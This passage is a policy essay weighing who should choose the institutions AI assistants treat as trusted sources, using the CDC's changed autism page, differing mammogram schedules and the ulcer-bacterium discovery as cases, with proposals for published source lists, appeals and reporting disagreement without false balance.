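The AI company can act fastest, since it can stop using a page on the day the page changes. It can also judge the CDC's dose schedule separately from the CDC's autism page, and it has a record of which answers people complain about. ChatGPT's answers on measles are a decent argument for letting the company decide which institutions to trust.

Government has the best claim to decide which institutions count as trusted when people ask about its own rules, because nobody else can say with authority how much a benefit pays or which form a visa application needs. Voters can also remove a government, but they can't remove OpenAI's board.

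Professional societies have expertise and some independence from ministers. The American Academy of Pediatrics issued a statement on the autism page on November 20, the day after the change (Patient Care Online, 2025). It could respond that quickly partly because Kennedy doesn't choose its leaders.

An independent certifier can hold a ministry, a charity and a drug company to the same standard. If it applied the Patient Information Forum's rules on accountability and documentation to the autism page, it would have a strong case for failing it without having to judge the page's scientific claims.

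A panel drawn from several countries would be harder for any one government to control. It could compare the advice of health bodies in countries such as Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and the United States, and flag any whose advice differs from the others.

Finally, users could decide for themselves, since they live with the consequences. Consumer Reports advises telling a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals, then following the links to check them. This is generally good advice, but a parent who followed it when asking about autism could still get the CDC's new page.

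| Decider | Political capture | Commercial interest | Dissent that proves right | Accountability for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Needs governments' goodwill | Partners, advertisers and its own products | Can admit it quickly | Customers can leave, and courts may find it liable |
| Government | The most exposed | Usually low | Slow to admit it | Voters, legislators and courts |
| Professional society | Fairly independent of ministers | Members' incomes and sponsors | Often slow | Mainly its members |
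| Independent certifier | Fairly low | Fees from those it judges | Can admit a careful dissenter | Can withdraw its mark, but may have no power to compensate anyone |
| Panel from several countries | Low for any one government | Depends on its funders | Slow, because members must agree | Unclear |
| User | Low, though propaganda may work | Low | Can admit anything | Bears the harm |

### Political pressure

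Governments can change official advice by choosing the people who write it. In September 2026 Kennedy appointed eight new members to the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel that recommends screening tests and other preventive care (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). Someone has to appoint the members, and the new ones may well judge the evidence fairly. But if a library lists the task force as a trusted source, its recommendations will count as trusted whoever its members are.

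An AI company choosing the trusted institutions could also be swayed by politics. Google and Musk's company supply the models behind America.gov, so both have a reason to avoid offending the administration.

A panel from several countries offers real protection, at least on paper. Suppose each of five national bodies gives wrong advice on 10% of questions, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are wrong about the same question is

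10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

It's reasonable to treat the five bodies as independent when the risk is political capture, because Kennedy has no authority over NICE, but not when the risk is scientific error, because all five read the same trials. If all five share half of each body's errors, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time. A panel would have done little to speed up recognition that COVID-19 spreads through the air, because both the World Health Organization and the CDC were slow to acknowledge it.

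National bodies also disagree for good reasons. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40, while the NHS invites women every three years from about 50. Each must weigh the cancers that earlier screening finds against false alarms, unnecessary treatment and cost. A panel that had to pick one schedule would hide a choice that many women would want to know about.

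### Commercial and institutional interests

License fees and advertising give the AI company an obvious conflict of interest, but the other candidates have conflicts too. If a bar association approved legal sources, it would be choosing free guides for people who might otherwise hire its members. A society of surgeons would have a similar conflict over advice about when to operate.

Certifiers need money and expertise, and both tend to come from the industry they judge. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) lists Amazon, CVS Health, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic among the contributors to its guide on health advice chatbots. They know the subject well, but Mayo hopes to license its own model. The list also includes patient groups such as the Celiac Disease Foundation, which should provide some balance if they have real influence over the text.

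A government can be the user's opponent even when it has nothing to sell. People ask about tax, benefits and immigration because they are in a dispute with the state, or fear one. The gaps in the US Labor Department's compilation of unemployment insurance law would have hurt claimants, though nothing suggests the department acted in bad faith. An assistant that answers questions about a public agency should probably also use a source that advises people in disputes with that agency, such as a legal-aid charity.

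### Dissenters who turn out to be right

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium caused many ulcers. They were right, and antibiotics now cure most of these ulcers. An assistant that relied on the official guidance of the time would have kept recommending drugs that only reduced the acid.

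Most dissenting claims never prove right. If three of every 100 eventually do, a library that includes all 100 also includes 97 false ones. It would be safer for the assistant to leave such claims out of its recommendations but describe them, with the evidence on each side, to anyone who asks.

It also helps to ask what would prove the dissenters wrong. Marshall and Warren's theory implied that antibiotics should stop ulcers from coming back, which researchers could test. The statement that "studies have not ruled out a link" offers no such prediction. Supporters of the claim that vaccines cause autism have long presented it as suppressed dissent, and it now appears that way on the CDC's page, with the authority of a government website. The claim could therefore get past either a rule that favored official sources or one that favored neglected ones.

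### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a parent skips a vaccine after an assistant quotes the CDC's autism page, and the child catches measles. Each organization involved would have a plausible defense. The AI company could say it quoted the government accurately, HHS could say its page never told anyone to refuse a vaccine, and a certifier, if one had approved the CDC, could say it had judged only the agency's procedures. The parent may never find out who put the CDC on the list of trusted institutions.

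Before voting to confirm Kennedy, Senator Cassidy obtained a commitment that the CDC's website would keep its statement that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC kept the statement as a heading, but added an asterisk and rewrote the text below to dispute it. Making users responsible for judging answers is no better. In the KFF poll that Washington and Yilma describe, 56% of adults, including half of those who used AI, were not confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's answers.

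None of the six candidates passes every test, but they have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to divide the work. Official texts should settle what the law is and what public programs pay for. For medical claims, an AI company could compare several bodies that don't depend on the same government or funder, and investigate whenever one disagrees with the others, even if it is the user's own government. The user should choose the country. Outsiders need to be able to check each job, whoever does it.

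### Public lists and reasons

An AI company could publish a list of the institutions it trusts, the topics it trusts them on and the date of each change. Neither Microsoft nor YouTube publishes such a list in full. The objection that spammers will exploit published ranking rules is much weaker for a list of institutions, because spammers can't turn themselves into a listed institution such as the CDC.

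The makers also need to publish the rules about which questions an assistant declines, because a list of sources would not have explained America.gov's refusals. When Lotz asked America.gov about its rules, the reply was "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions". Outsiders can still look for changes by asking the same questions every day. If a chatbot normally refuses a question 10% of the time by chance, five refusals in a row should happen only once in 100,000 sets of five (0.1⁵). Testers would need to wait more than two hours between attempts on America.gov, because a stored answer would make one refusal look like several.

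The list should give a reason for each inclusion, and each inclusion should apply only while its reason remains true. If a company includes an agency because its scientists review the evidence, a page changed without their review no longer qualifies. The company could hold back any revision that cites no new evidence and shows no sign of the usual review, and keep the previous version, with a label, until someone has checked the change. This might well have caught the autism page. Urgent warnings, such as drug recalls, would need an exemption. The rule also wouldn't exclude guidance from a politically chosen panel that followed every procedure.

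### Appeals

NetDoktor had to go to court to challenge its treatment, and few small charities could afford to do that. An AI company could offer a cheaper route. Publishers could ask to be included, anyone could object to a source, and people who didn't make the original decision would review it and publish their reasons.

American law already lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published, and HHS has received a request to correct the autism page. The weakness of this process is that HHS considers requests about its own website, whereas an AI company's reviewers would at least not have written the page.

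Campaigners would also use an appeals process. McCullough's foundation could apply for inclusion, and its supporters could file thousands of identical objections to the listing of the American Academy of Pediatrics. Reviewers should therefore decide on the evidence submitted and ignore the number of complaints. Publicly explaining a rejection takes work, but one good explanation can answer every identical objection.

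### Showing disagreement between institutions

When trusted bodies disagree, an assistant can report the disagreement instead of silently choosing a side, but this risks false balance. Researchers put 50 questions to each of five consumer chatbots in February 2025 and judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. Some of these answers hedged in ways that put scientific and unscientific claims on an equal footing. The questions included familiar misinformation themes, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, and the models are now old, so the figure doesn't describe today's assistants. But false balance could easily return if a company simply told its model to present both sides.

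An AI asked whether vaccines cause autism should start with the conclusion that decades of research have found no link, rather than say that experts disagree. It should then explain that the CDC's website has suggested otherwise since November 2025, that the agency reportedly made the change without consulting its own scientists, and that the American Academy of Pediatrics rejects it. This takes three or four sentences, and a parent who later finds the CDC's page will understand why it differs.

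When asked about mammograms, the assistant should give both the American and British schedules and explain the trade-off, because the schedules reflect different judgments about costs and harms. In law, two state supreme courts may interpret the same lease clause in opposite ways, but a tenant with a state-law claim mainly needs the decision that applies to their lease.
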